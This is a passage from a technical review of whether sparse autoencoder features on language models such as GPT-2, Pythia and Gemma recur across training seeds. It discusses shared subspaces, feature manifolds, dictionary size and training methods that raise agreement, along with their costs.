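Stable features are active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on only 0.18%, so masking equal numbers of each would remove fewer unstable activations. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues masked four unstable features for every stable one, which by these averages removed about 1.6 times as many unstable activations as stable ones. Masking the unstable features still had only a small effect on reconstruction and prediction, while masking the stable features did much more damage. The difference remained when they rescaled each damaged reconstruction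 to its original length.

This is good evidence that a typical unstable feature matters little, even when it is active. It is weaker evidence about individual exceptions, because the test masks random groups of features and averages over ordinary text. A feature that changes the model's behaviour in one rare situation would barely affect the result. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that two runs share few of their 50 most important features, which is another reason not to assume that important features are stable.

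### Different vectors in the same subspace

When an unstable feature fails to recur, the other run may have missed that part of the activations entirely, or it may have covered the same part with different vectors. To find out which, Gerasimov and colleagues examined the unstable features of each run as a group. They first measured the group's effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors fills. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the matrix formed by the vectors, then

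$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The effective rank of five vectors of equal length is 5 if they are perpendicular and close to 1 if they are nearly parallel. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, unstable features had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable features. Unstable features are thus concentrated in fewer dimensions, but they are low-dimensional only in comparison with stable ones.

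They then tested whether the concentration is in the same place each time. Let $P_a$ be the projection onto the $r$ main directions of the unstable features in run $a$, and let $X_s$ be the matrix of unstable decoder vectors in run $s$. The share of $X_s$ that lies in run $a$'s subspace is

$$\frac{\lVert P_a X_s\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s\rVert_F^2}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. A random subspace would capture $r/768$ on average, so a 450-dimensional one would get 59% by chance. The main directions of run $s$ itself capture the most that any $r$ directions can. Subspaces from other runs did nearly as well as this maximum, so the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region.

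Gerasimov and colleagues got similar results with a classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors. It worked almost equally well on that run and on another, with an F1 score of about 0.73 for features that never reappeared. Unstable features therefore occupy a region distinct from the rest of the dictionary, which wouldn't be the case if their vectors followed the general shape of the activations.

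Two runs can share a subspace in this sense and still decompose the activation for a particular input differently. The measurements compare sets of decoder vectors, not codes, so they do not show that the unstable features active on a given token in each run reconstruct the same part of the activation.

### A synthetic version

Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic example to show how a shared subspace could produce unstable features. It had 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight true features, each with a weight of 1.

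TopK SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly in every run. The learned features for the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true ones poorly. As a group, however, they had a lower effective rank than the other learned features, and the subspaces they spanned were more similar across runs than random subspaces. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the true dictionary violates the spark condition and the uniqueness theorem does not guarantee full recovery.

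Gerasimov and colleagues interpret this as each run choosing different vectors within the shared plane, but that can't be the whole explanation. Twenty vectors spread around a plane are 18 degrees apart on average, and two vectors count as a match at a cosine of 0.7, which allows them to be 46 degrees apart. If every run had learned 20 such vectors, almost any vector in the plane would have a match in every other run, and the reappearance probability would be near 1. So either many of the learned vectors pointed partly out of the plane, or only a few lay in it. This problem doesn't apply to GPT-2, where the unstable features can differ along hundreds of dimensions.

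The example also shows that features can be unstable even when the data contain enough information to find them. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs on which exactly one unstable feature was active and added that feature's contribution back to the reconstruction error. If the SAE has identified the other features correctly, the result is close to a single true feature from the plane. They sorted these results into 20 clusters and used the cluster centres as decoder vectors, which brought the dictionary substantially closer to the true features.

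Gerasimov and colleagues present this as a diagnostic, not a practical training method. It requires knowing how many features lie in the plane, and reconstruction didn't improve when they froze the new vectors and retrained the encoder. It may also work so well because every true feature in the synthetic example has a weight of 1, which concentrates its contributions at a single point, whereas real features vary in strength. They accept that the example shows one possible mechanism and doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

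### Two readings of the same result

These runs offer some support for a consistency standard. The features that contribute most on GPT-2 are largely the ones that recur across runs, and most of this recurrence disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2. Pooling features from several runs also produced a more stable dictionary without losing explained variance.

The plateau at 8% and the shared subspace are the findings that matter most to the case for accepting several dictionaries. If runs cover the same region with different vectors, forcing them to use the same vectors may impose a convention rather than reveal anything about the model. Paulo and Belrose similarly see an SAE as a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features that the model truly uses. But this view has to account for the stable features. When about half of a dictionary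 recurs in at least 95% of other runs, the seed has little effect on that half, which is mostly determined by the data and the training method.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the unstable region has correct individual vectors. In the synthetic example it did, and the SAEs missed them, so better training could in principle have removed the instability. In GPT-2 there may be no preferred vectors in that region, in which case longer or better training would not uncover any. Both cases can produce the same reappearance probabilities and shared subspace, so to tell them apart researchers would have to check whether the competing dictionaries reconstruct the region equally well and whether a better optimiser keeps returning to one of them.

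## Evidence that different dictionaries can describe the same structure

Paulo and Belrose reject the hope that researchers could list every feature of a model, which might let them verify, say, that it will never lie. This hope presupposes that there is one objective list. They instead call SAE features a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", and see feature discovery as dividing that space into categories, each of which we can divide further.

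They attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the loss. This doesn't show that different dictionaries can be equally good, because a run that stops at a poor optimum has found a worse dictionary. To show this, one needs cases where the dictionaries differ and none of them is a mistake. Researchers have looked for such cases in dictionaries of different sizes and in concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

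### Moving features between dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, defined as units that are unique, complete and atomic (not made of smaller units). They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 8. To compare them, they developed stitching, which moves features from one SAE into another and measures how the reconstruction error changes.

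Adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one reduces the error if the smaller SAE was missing what the feature covers. If the smaller SAE already covers it, the error rises because the reconstruction now includes the same thing twice. Trying every combination of features would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted them by cosine similarity. They called a feature novel if its similarity to its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and a reconstruction feature otherwise. When they added features one at a time, novel features tended to reduce the error and reconstruction features tended to increase it.

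Of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest SAE. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Squared error was higher on inputs that activated this feature than on other inputs, by 0.59 for the smallest SAE and 0.29 for the larger one. Adding the novel features to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was 18% lower than the smallest SAE's, so roughly half of the improvement seems to come from information that the smallest SAE did not capture at all.

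The reconstruction features represent information that the smaller SAE already captured, but divide it up differently. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's features at once, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined those features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one feature for each colour and each shape has six features and uses two of them for a blue square, while a dictionary with one feature for each combination has nine and uses one. The second dictionary is sparser, so a sparsity penalty favours it, even though it contains no new information.

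### Splitting features into smaller pieces

If large SAEs learn combinations, we should be able to take their features apart. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder vectors instead of a network's activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each of the 49,152 decoder vectors of a large GPT-2 SAE. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein split into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

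The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. To check that the pieces made sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's pieces and asked it to pick that feature's description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The pieces also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each piece with the nearest decoder vector from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse.

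These results show that many features in large SAEs share parts. However, 45% of the variance remained unexplained, so the features may contain more than those parts. The Einstein vector, for example, may well have a component of its own besides the ones for Germany and science.

How finely an SAE splits features also depends on how it was trained. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained a small meta-SAE alongside the main one and penalised the main SAE whenever the meta-SAE could easily rebuild its decoder vectors. Features that had responded to tokens with several meanings split into more specific ones, and their automated interpretability scores rose by 7.6%. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the language model's loss by 3.1%, slightly more than the 2.5% for an SAE trained without the penalty.

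Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of atomic features, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose one that suits the task. Their tests show why a general rule would be hard to give. When they used the best single feature as a classifier on eight datasets, the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset. When they removed features to disrupt one concept without affecting others, larger SAEs tended to do worse, but not consistently. They acknowledge that their methods can't determine which size to use.

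### What carries over from size to seed

None of this shows that two runs of the same size will disagree. Leask and colleagues wrote the best-known paper against canonical units, yet when they compared GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, 94% of the features had a match above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose, who found much less agreement, point out that these SAEs were mostly smaller than their own and used ReLU instead of TopK.

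Agreement at a fixed size can't make a dictionary canonical. Every run with six features might learn the colours and shapes, and every run with nine might learn their combinations. PW-MCC would be 1 at both sizes, and we would still have to choose between them. Several runs could also agree on a composed feature without revealing that it is composed, as with the mixed features in the synthetic tests.

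In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) challenge the idea that features keep changing as dictionaries grow. They prove that if a network's activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, then under certain conditions a dictionary that is too small still recovers the most common ones. Increasing the size should therefore add features without replacing those already found. To test this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the decoder vectors in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match above 0.7 in every larger SAE.

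Peng and colleagues also found that features lost through splitting can return. In an SAE with 2,048 features, the one for words beginning with "a" missed most of those beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as", because more specific features activated on them instead. In the SAE with 131,072 features, a general "a" feature again covered at least 93% of each group. The loss disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest. This suggests that splitting comes mainly from allowing too few active features and does not mean that the network lacks a general feature. The SAE that Leask and colleagues took apart had only about 42 active features per token, so the same explanation might apply to the Einstein feature.

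These results weaken the argument from size but don't remove it. About 3,000 features persisted, a small part of a dictionary of 131,072, and a cosine of 0.7 is a lenient threshold. Peng and colleagues also note that their predictions still need testing on the residual stream, the focus of most of the dispute about seeds.

### Concepts on curved surfaces

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) contains the argument that applies most directly to seeds. An SAE treats each concept as a direction, but some concepts have many values that shade into one another. In the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in a circle, years along a spiral and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. They call such shapes manifolds.

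These shapes also affect the model's output. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly.

An SAE can represent a manifold with a small, fixed group of decoder vectors that span the space in which the manifold lies, or it can tile the manifold with many features that each respond to one region. Bhalla and colleagues argue that many bases and tilings can represent the same manifold, so different seeds may lead to "different but equally valid decompositions". Paulo and Belrose had similarly suggested that runs might find different ways of expressing nonlinear features in linear terms.

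### A free choice on a circle

Suppose the activations lie uniformly on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has the four decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Every point lies on one of these vectors or between two neighbours, so the SAE can reconstruct it exactly with at most two active features. For instance, the point at 30 degrees is 0.87 times the first vector plus 0.5 times the second. The encoder can compute these coefficients by taking the inner product of the point with each vector and setting negative results to zero.

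If we rotate all four vectors by the same angle, the reconstruction is still exact, at most two features are active, and the sum of the activations still averages $4/\pi \approx 1.27$. The baseline loss and the TopK loss are each the same for every rotation, so the seed determines which rotation a run learns. More data or longer training would not change this.

If two runs learn random rotations, each vector is at most 45 degrees from its partner after matching, and every angle $\delta$ up to that limit is equally likely. The average matched cosine is

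$$\frac{4}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/4}\cos\delta\;d\delta = \frac{4}{\pi}\sin\frac{\pi}{4} \approx 0.90$$

The lowest possible value is $\cos 45° \approx 0.707$, so every feature would always pass the 0.7 threshold. The runs would have an average PW-MCC of 0.90, higher than the best result on Pythia-160M. By the criterion that Gerasimov and colleagues use, all four features would be perfectly stable, even though their directions are arbitrary. The difference between dictionaries can still matter to anyone labelling the features, because when two dictionaries are 45 degrees apart, a quarter of the inputs that activate a feature do not activate its partner.

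Three vectors 120 degrees apart are also enough to reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active. But an ordinary encoder can only approximate the required activations, so this is an alternative dictionary rather than an equally good SAE. This dictionary also shows a problem with ignoring sign. Rotating it by 60 degrees makes each vector the opposite of one of the originals, so PW-MCC is 1 even though no rotated vector points in the same direction as any original.

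Real concepts may leave less freedom in the choice of dictionary than a uniform circle does. The days of the week form seven clusters, and when points cluster, a penalty on the sum of activations favours some rotations of the dictionary over others. The loss of a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ would still be the same for every rotation, because every rotation gives a perfect reconstruction. But a feature that points at Monday is easier to label than one that points between Monday and Tuesday, so dictionaries that reconstruct equally well aren't necessarily equally useful.

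A free choice of directions in two dimensions, as on the circle, can't explain features that have no match at all. With 24 evenly spaced vectors, each vector in one dictionary is within 7.5 degrees of a vector in the other, and finer tiling brings them even closer. Low similarity requires more dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, a vector that points equally along all the axes has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{d}$ with each of them, which is 0.58 for three dimensions and 0.33 for nine. Days and colours occupy only a few dimensions each, so rotations within one such concept could produce mediocre matches but not the near-zero ones that Paulo and Belrose found. The region that unstable features share across runs on GPT-2 has hundreds of dimensions, which leaves much more room for them to differ.

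### How SAEs cover curved surfaces in practice

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. With 4, 8 and 24 features, the SAEs covered the circle with more and more tiles, and the loss fell slightly each time. A simple calculation shows why the gain is small. For an exact reconstruction with $n$ evenly spaced vectors, the sum of the activations averages

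$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

This is 1.27 for four vectors, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24, so adding more vectors after the first few lowers the sparsity penalty only slightly.

When the distance from the centre also varied, so that a concept could be weak or strong, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra features at about two per dimension. Michaud and colleagues, who consider this kind of data more realistic, think the SAEs had learned one vector in each direction along each axis. For a circle, this is the four-vector dictionary described above.

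Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of tiling in published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Fine tiling should produce many nearly parallel decoder vectors, but they found few. In the SAE they examined more closely, when a feature had a very similar neighbour, that neighbour never activated. They leave open whether tiling takes up much of a real SAE. If it does, the SAE could find far fewer distinct features than its size suggests. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million distinct ones because most of the rest went to a single common manifold.

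Bhalla and colleagues built a larger synthetic test with 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of points from four of them, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features and values of $k$ from 3 to 25, then measured how well they could reconstruct each manifold using roughly as many features as it has dimensions. Reconstruction was best near $k = 4$. With a smaller $k$, manifolds broke up across unrelated groups of features, and with a larger $k$, many redundant features were active for each point. Even the best result can't fully capture the manifolds, because specifying a point on each of four manifolds takes about ten coordinates on average, and an SAE with $k = 4$ has only four active features.

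Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19. The SAEs needed far more features to reconstruct a manifold than the manifold has dimensions. Individual features responded to overlapping regions. On the manifold of calendar years, most SAEs had some features that were active for one year in every ten and others that tracked the decade. Bhalla and colleagues call this state "dilution", in which the SAE preserves the shape of the manifold but spreads it over many partly redundant features.

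This is good evidence that SAEs divide some concepts in ways that hide their structure. It is weaker evidence that the alternatives are equally valid, because Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution a poor solution compared with compact capture. Some differences between diluted dictionaries could come only from which redundant features each one contains.

They also don't test whether manifolds cause runs with different seeds to disagree, but offer this as an explanation of earlier findings. The closest experiment compares SAEs with different designs and settings, not runs that differ only in seed. Decoder vectors matched poorly across these SAEs, while the codes for inputs from a particular manifold had a very similar geometry. Some of that similarity is expected, since any SAE that reconstructs the inputs well has to preserve their arrangement. Gerasimov and colleagues do compare unstable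 subspaces across seeds, but they cover the unstable features as a whole and don't link them to particular concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues point out that if only groups of decoder vectors carry meaning, as this account holds, applications that rely on single features lose their justification. A feature that seems interpretable on its own could then be an artefact of how researchers evaluate it.

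### Can curved surfaces come from fixed features?

Peng and colleagues argue that curved surfaces are compatible with a fixed set of atomic features. Features whose activations vary together can trace a curve, even if each one is an ordinary direction. In their SAEs, small sets of features were enough to recover the manifolds for dates and colours.

They also prove a uniqueness theorem that covers dictionaries of different sizes. Suppose a dictionary of $M$ features describes every activation exactly with at most $K$ features active, and the features occur in every combination with sufficiently varied strengths. Then no other dictionary can describe all the activations using fewer than $K$ features for each. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ features must use at least $2K$ of them for some activations.

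However, the theorem doesn't apply to the circle, because it assumes that the dictionary satisfies the spark condition, which four vectors in a plane never do for $K = 2$. The four-vector dictionary shows that fixed features can produce a circle, but the circle doesn't determine which four vectors they are. To answer Bhalla and colleagues, one would have to show that a network's activations favour particular vectors within the space of each manifold.

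### Telling a free choice from a failed search

Runs can also disagree because one stopped at a poor optimum, or because they have spare capacity and, for example, duplicate different features. Barez and colleagues still list as an open concern whether SAEs find true features or just one of many decompositions. Several tests could help separate these explanations, but they require more than comparing decoder vectors.

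Stitching two runs of the same size would be a good start. If adding an unmatched feature from run B reduces run A's reconstruction error, run A's dictionary is missing something. Run A may have stopped at a poor optimum, or both dictionaries may be too small and have left out different things. If the error rises, run A already covers the same part of the activations with other vectors, which we would expect from either a free choice between equally good dictionaries or spare capacity. Researchers should measure the error on inputs that activate the added feature, because a rare feature would barely change the average over all text.

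Spare capacity should be the easier of the two to recognise. If the dictionaries differ because of near-copies of a few features, removing those copies from both should barely change the reconstruction and make the remaining features match.

To test whether the choice between two dictionaries is free, one could gradually rotate run A's vectors towards run B's within the space they share, recomputing the best sparse codes at each step. On the circle, the error would stay the same throughout. If the error rises in between, the two dictionaries are separate optima, and if it is lower at one end, the dictionary at that end is better. A constant error would be strong evidence that the objective does not determine which dictionary is learned, though the network might still use particular directions.

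The activations within the shared space can help show whether the SAEs missed individual features. If what remains after subtracting the well-identified features clusters around a few directions, as it did in the synthetic example by Gerasimov and colleagues, the SAEs probably missed some. If it spreads evenly over a surface, the activations contain no particular directions for the runs to agree on.

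Another check is to vary dictionary size and sparsity. If Peng and colleagues are right, runs should agree on more of the disputed features as researchers enlarge the dictionary and allow enough active features. That shouldn't happen if a concept is a smooth surface with no preferred directions. Extra features would then only divide the surface more finely, and cosine similarity could rise simply because neighbouring features are closer together. A fair test would therefore also have to compare the codes, on inputs such as dates and colours, across runs that differ only in seed.

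## Training methods that raise agreement, and what they cost

Researchers can make runs agree more without first determining why they disagree. Some methods train several SAEs to resemble one another, while others restrict the solutions a single run can reach or keep only the features that recur across many runs. Most of these methods require more computation, worsen reconstruction or leave fewer usable features, and it is often hard to judge from the published results how large these drawbacks are.

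### Training SAEs to resemble one another

Marks and colleagues add a penalty to the loss that encourages SAEs to agree. Their method, mutual feature regularisation, trains $N$ SAEs in parallel and uses the penalty from the first section, with weight $\alpha$, to pull each feature towards its nearest neighbour in the other SAEs. It also restarts an SAE from new random weights if too many of its features are inactive early in training.

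The evidence for the penalty comes from a synthetic test with 512 true features in 256 dimensions. In two ordinary TopK SAEs, features that resembled one in the other run also tended to resemble a true feature, with a correlation of 0.625. But about 15 features in each SAE had a close match in the other run and resembled no true feature. These features were rarely active, and some starting weights produced only about five of them. Restarting any SAE that had many inactive features reliably brought the number down to about five and raised the correlation to 0.668.

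SAEs trained with both the restarts and the penalty recovered more of the true features than ordinary SAEs did, and the spurious matches disappeared. Much of the improvement may come from the restarts, since adding the penalty to them changed the final reconstruction error by only 2.4%. The description of the data is inconsistent. Each activation contains three features from one group according to the published recipe, but the paper gives the number as 36 and sets $k$ to 36. If three is correct, the SAEs used twelve times as many active features as they needed.

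Marks and colleagues trained five SAEs together on the output of GPT-2's first MLP, with 3,072 features each and $k$ ranging from 6 to 30. Their reconstruction error was 17.5% lower than that of separately trained SAEs at $k = 6$ but 8.6% higher at $k = 30$. (The paper's headline improvement is 21.2% because it divides by the new error instead of the old one.) We would expect this pattern if the penalty pulls the five SAEs towards a compromise that suits the sparsest ones best.

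Replacing the MLP's output with the SAE's reconstruction also gave a next-token loss 3.5–8.6% lower than with the separately trained SAEs. However, the loss was still between 9.4 and 10.1, compared with 3.12 for the intact model and 10.8 for guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The SAEs were trained on only 2 million tokens, and GPT-2 could barely predict text with any of them in place, so the improvement is weak evidence about how the method would affect SAEs that work.

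Marks and colleagues report no agreement score for GPT-2. They also didn't test whether two separately trained groups of SAEs would agree with each other, the comparison that matters for reproducibility. Within a group, a large enough $\alpha$ would make the SAEs agree on any data.

We can work out what to expect between groups. Suppose that each run's vector has a cosine of $c$ with a true feature and that the runs' errors are unrelated. Two ordinary runs then agree at $c^2$, as the section on synthetic data explained. If the penalty brings $N$ runs to their average, much of the error cancels, and two groups agree at

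$$\frac{c^2}{c^2 + (1-c^2)/N}$$

With $c = 0.9$, agreement is 0.90 between groups of two SAEs and 0.96 between groups of five, up from 0.81 between single runs. But if the data don't determine the directions, as on the circle in the previous section, each group ends up with its own rotation, and two groups agree no better than two single runs.

### Putting the features in order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, narrow the set of solutions by giving features a fixed order. Their ordered SAE computes a TopK code as usual, then drops every feature after position $\ell$ and reconstructs the activation from the rest. The loss averages over all possible cut-offs:

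$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} p(\ell)\,\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \le \ell} z_i w_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

This technique is called nested dropout. Feature 1 contributes at every cut-off, while the last feature contributes only when the SAE uses the whole dictionary, so training tends to put the most useful features first. Matryoshka SAEs use the same kind of loss with only a handful of cut-offs, so features between two cut-offs remain interchangeable.

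Fixing the order can't raise PW-MCC by itself, because the matching ignores order. But making every prefix useful may also narrow the choice of directions. It does for a linear autoencoder with perpendicular decoder vectors. Ordinary training of that model determines only the space the vectors span, while nested dropout recovers the principal components.

Wang and colleagues state a similar theorem for sparse codes. It assumes that the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition and that the activations are exact sparse sums with no negative coefficients. Under these assumptions, every optimum of the loss should be the true dictionary, with its features sorted from most to least frequent.

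This can't hold in general, as a small example shows. Suppose two true features point 45 degrees apart and every input contains one of them at strength 1, the first on 60% of inputs and the second on 40%. The SAE can use only one feature per input. With the true dictionary, the full reconstruction is perfect, but cutting off the dictionary after the first feature gives an average squared error of 0.4. If the SAE instead represents every input with the first vector, the error is 0.2 at both cut-offs. This wrong solution has the lower loss whenever the first cut-off gets more than half the weight. A real ordered SAE spreads the weight over far more cut-offs, but it may still distort early features to reduce the error of short prefixes.

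Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 true features in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time and some much more common than others:

| | Agreement between runs | Similarity to true features | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.026 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.007 |

The ordered SAEs did better on all three measures. Their agreement of 0.66 is the square of 0.81, which is what unrelated errors would produce. The TopK runs agreed with each other more than with the truth, so they must have shared some errors.

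But on a second synthetic test, based on the data that Song and colleagues used, the ordered SAEs were only about as consistent as TopK SAEs and reconstructed the data less well.

Wang and colleagues compared ordered SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, both with 4,096 features. The ordered SAEs reconstructed slightly worse, so the comparison uses training checkpoints with similar error. The ordered SAEs' matched features came in a similar order across runs (rank correlation almost 0.8), and their earliest features agreed better than those of the Matryoshka SAEs. This advantage disappeared between the first 1,024 and 2,048 features, and over the whole dictionary the ordered SAEs agreed less. On Pythia-70M, the ordered SAEs agreed better than one type of Matryoshka SAE for only about the first 128 features, and another type was more consistent than they were. Ordering seems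 to concentrate agreement in the early features without raising the average.

Shared initialisation can also inflate agreement between ordered SAEs. Two that started from the same weights but were trained on different text collections ended with a similarity of 0.8 and almost the same feature order. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the later features, which hardly moved from their starting values.

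Archetypal SAEs restrict the solutions by tying decoder vectors to points derived from the training data, but Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from them on text.

### Making the codes easier to determine

The identifiable SAE of Nelson and colleagues makes three changes to a TopK SAE, which they add one at a time. First, activations can be negative, and the SAE keeps the $k$ scores with the largest absolute values. Next, an extra term in the loss pushes the decoder vectors that compete to represent an input closer to perpendicular. This is the restricted isometry score from the section on theorems, used as a penalty. Finally, the encoder refines its code in five steps instead of computing it in one:

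$$z^{(i)} = \mathrm{AbsTopK}\big(S z^{(i-1)} + W(x - b)\big), \qquad z^{(0)} = 0$$

The learned matrix $S$ lets the features already in the code influence which features the next step selects.

Nelson and colleagues trained all the variants on layer 12 of Pythia-160M with 4,096 features and $k = 40$. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above:

| Variant | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap | Next-token loss |
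|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 3.974 |
| + signed activations | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 4.004 |
| + conditioning penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 4.003 |
| + five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 3.906 |

Dictionary similarity is PW-MCC. Code overlap is the number of features that both runs activate on an input, divided by the number that at least one run activates. If each run activates 40 features on an input, an overlap of 0.398 means the runs share about 23, and 0.631 means they share about 31.

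Signed activations account for all of the improvement in agreement, but they also increased the squared error by about 7%. Nelson and colleagues didn't expect this increase, since earlier work had found that signed activations improve reconstruction. They suggest that differences in the training procedure may explain the discrepancy.

The conditioning penalty lowered the restricted isometry score from 0.183 to 0.114, as intended, but the runs then agreed less. To find out why, Nelson and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower method that builds a code one feature at a time. With this method, the penalty raised code overlap from 0.398 to 0.472. This suggests that a better-conditioned dictionary makes codes easier to reproduce. The SAE's own encoder benefited on the image model DINOv2, where overlap rose from 0.524 to 0.585, but not on Pythia.

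The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction but the lowest agreement between runs, scoring below the TopK baseline on both dictionary similarity and code overlap. It did better than the baseline on the distance between matched codes, which was 30% of a code's typical length, compared with 49% for the baseline. This distance gives more weight to strongly active features, so the runs may have agreed on those and differed in the weaker ones.

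The same encoder had worked well on synthetic data with 4,096 randomly chosen true features, where it reduced the squared error from 0.447 for TopK to 0.001 and raised dictionary similarity from 0.606 to 0.999. These data suited the encoder because the true activations could be negative and every input was an exact sparse sum of the features. On real activations, poor optimisation may not be the only obstacle, since Nelson and colleagues accept that the SAEs may also have been too small.

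### Which downstream scores to trust

Agreement would be worth some loss of reconstruction if it made features more useful. Nelson and colleagues tested whether it did, using three SAEBench scores. One of these, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier on a few SAE features and measures how well it detects a concept. The TopK baseline scored 0.909, and the modified versions scored between 0.906 and 0.908.

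The other two scores measure what happens when features are removed. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading association, such as one between profession and gender. It removes the features most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The baseline scored 0.381, and the modified SAEs scored between 0.293 and 0.348. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes features linked to one category and measures whether this harms the classifier for that category more than the classifiers for other categories. The baseline scored 0.043, and the modified SAEs scored between 0.031 and 0.044.

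Taken at face value, these results show no benefit from higher agreement and a loss on SCR. But Chanin advises researchers to abandon both SCR and TPP. In Chanin's tests on synthetic data, an SAE containing the exact true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When SCR removed 500 features, SAEs that were closer to the truth tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64. TPP at its usual setting had almost no correlation with how well an SAE recovered the true features.

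Noise is a problem too. Chanin evaluated one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times and calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable. With $s$ as the standard deviation across evaluations, the threshold is about $3.93s$:

| Score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.031 |
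| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.083 |

These thresholds apply to one SAE and are only a rough guide for others, but the differences in sparse probing and TPP that Nelson and colleagues found are far too small to be meaningful. Changes in next-token loss follow those in squared error, so they add little information about how useful the individual features are.

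The thresholds account for noise in the evaluation but not for differences between training runs. To measure those differences, Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka designs with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including SCR and TPP at some settings, a different design scored best for each seed. The most reliable downstream measure was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. To show that a more consistent SAE is also more useful, researchers would need a reliable downstream measure like sae-probes and several runs of each method.

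### Penalising large weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tests a standard technique from machine learning, a penalty on the size of the weights:

$$\lambda_w\big(\lVert W_{\mathrm{enc}}\rVert_2^2 + \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec}}\rVert_2^2\big)$$

The SAEs hold every decoder vector at length one, so only the encoder weights can shrink. If a feature improves reconstruction too little to offset the penalty on its encoder weights, those weights fall towards zero and the feature dies.

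For TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-70M, the share of surviving features that two runs had in common rose from under 2% to about 35% by Paulo and Belrose's strict definition. The average nearest-neighbour cosine rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

However, the penalty left about 90% of the features inactive. At $k = 40$, only 1,699 remained active, and 35% of those is about 600 shared features, compared with at most 330 before, so the number of shared features grew much less than the percentage. The initial percentage was also unusually low compared with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on the larger Pythia-160M.

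Smaller dictionaries tend to agree better even without the penalty, so the obvious control is an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features. The study didn't include one, but according to the paper, such an SAE would probably learn largely similar features. If so, the penalty is mainly an automatic way to choose a dictionary size. That could still be useful, but not to someone who needs the features that died.

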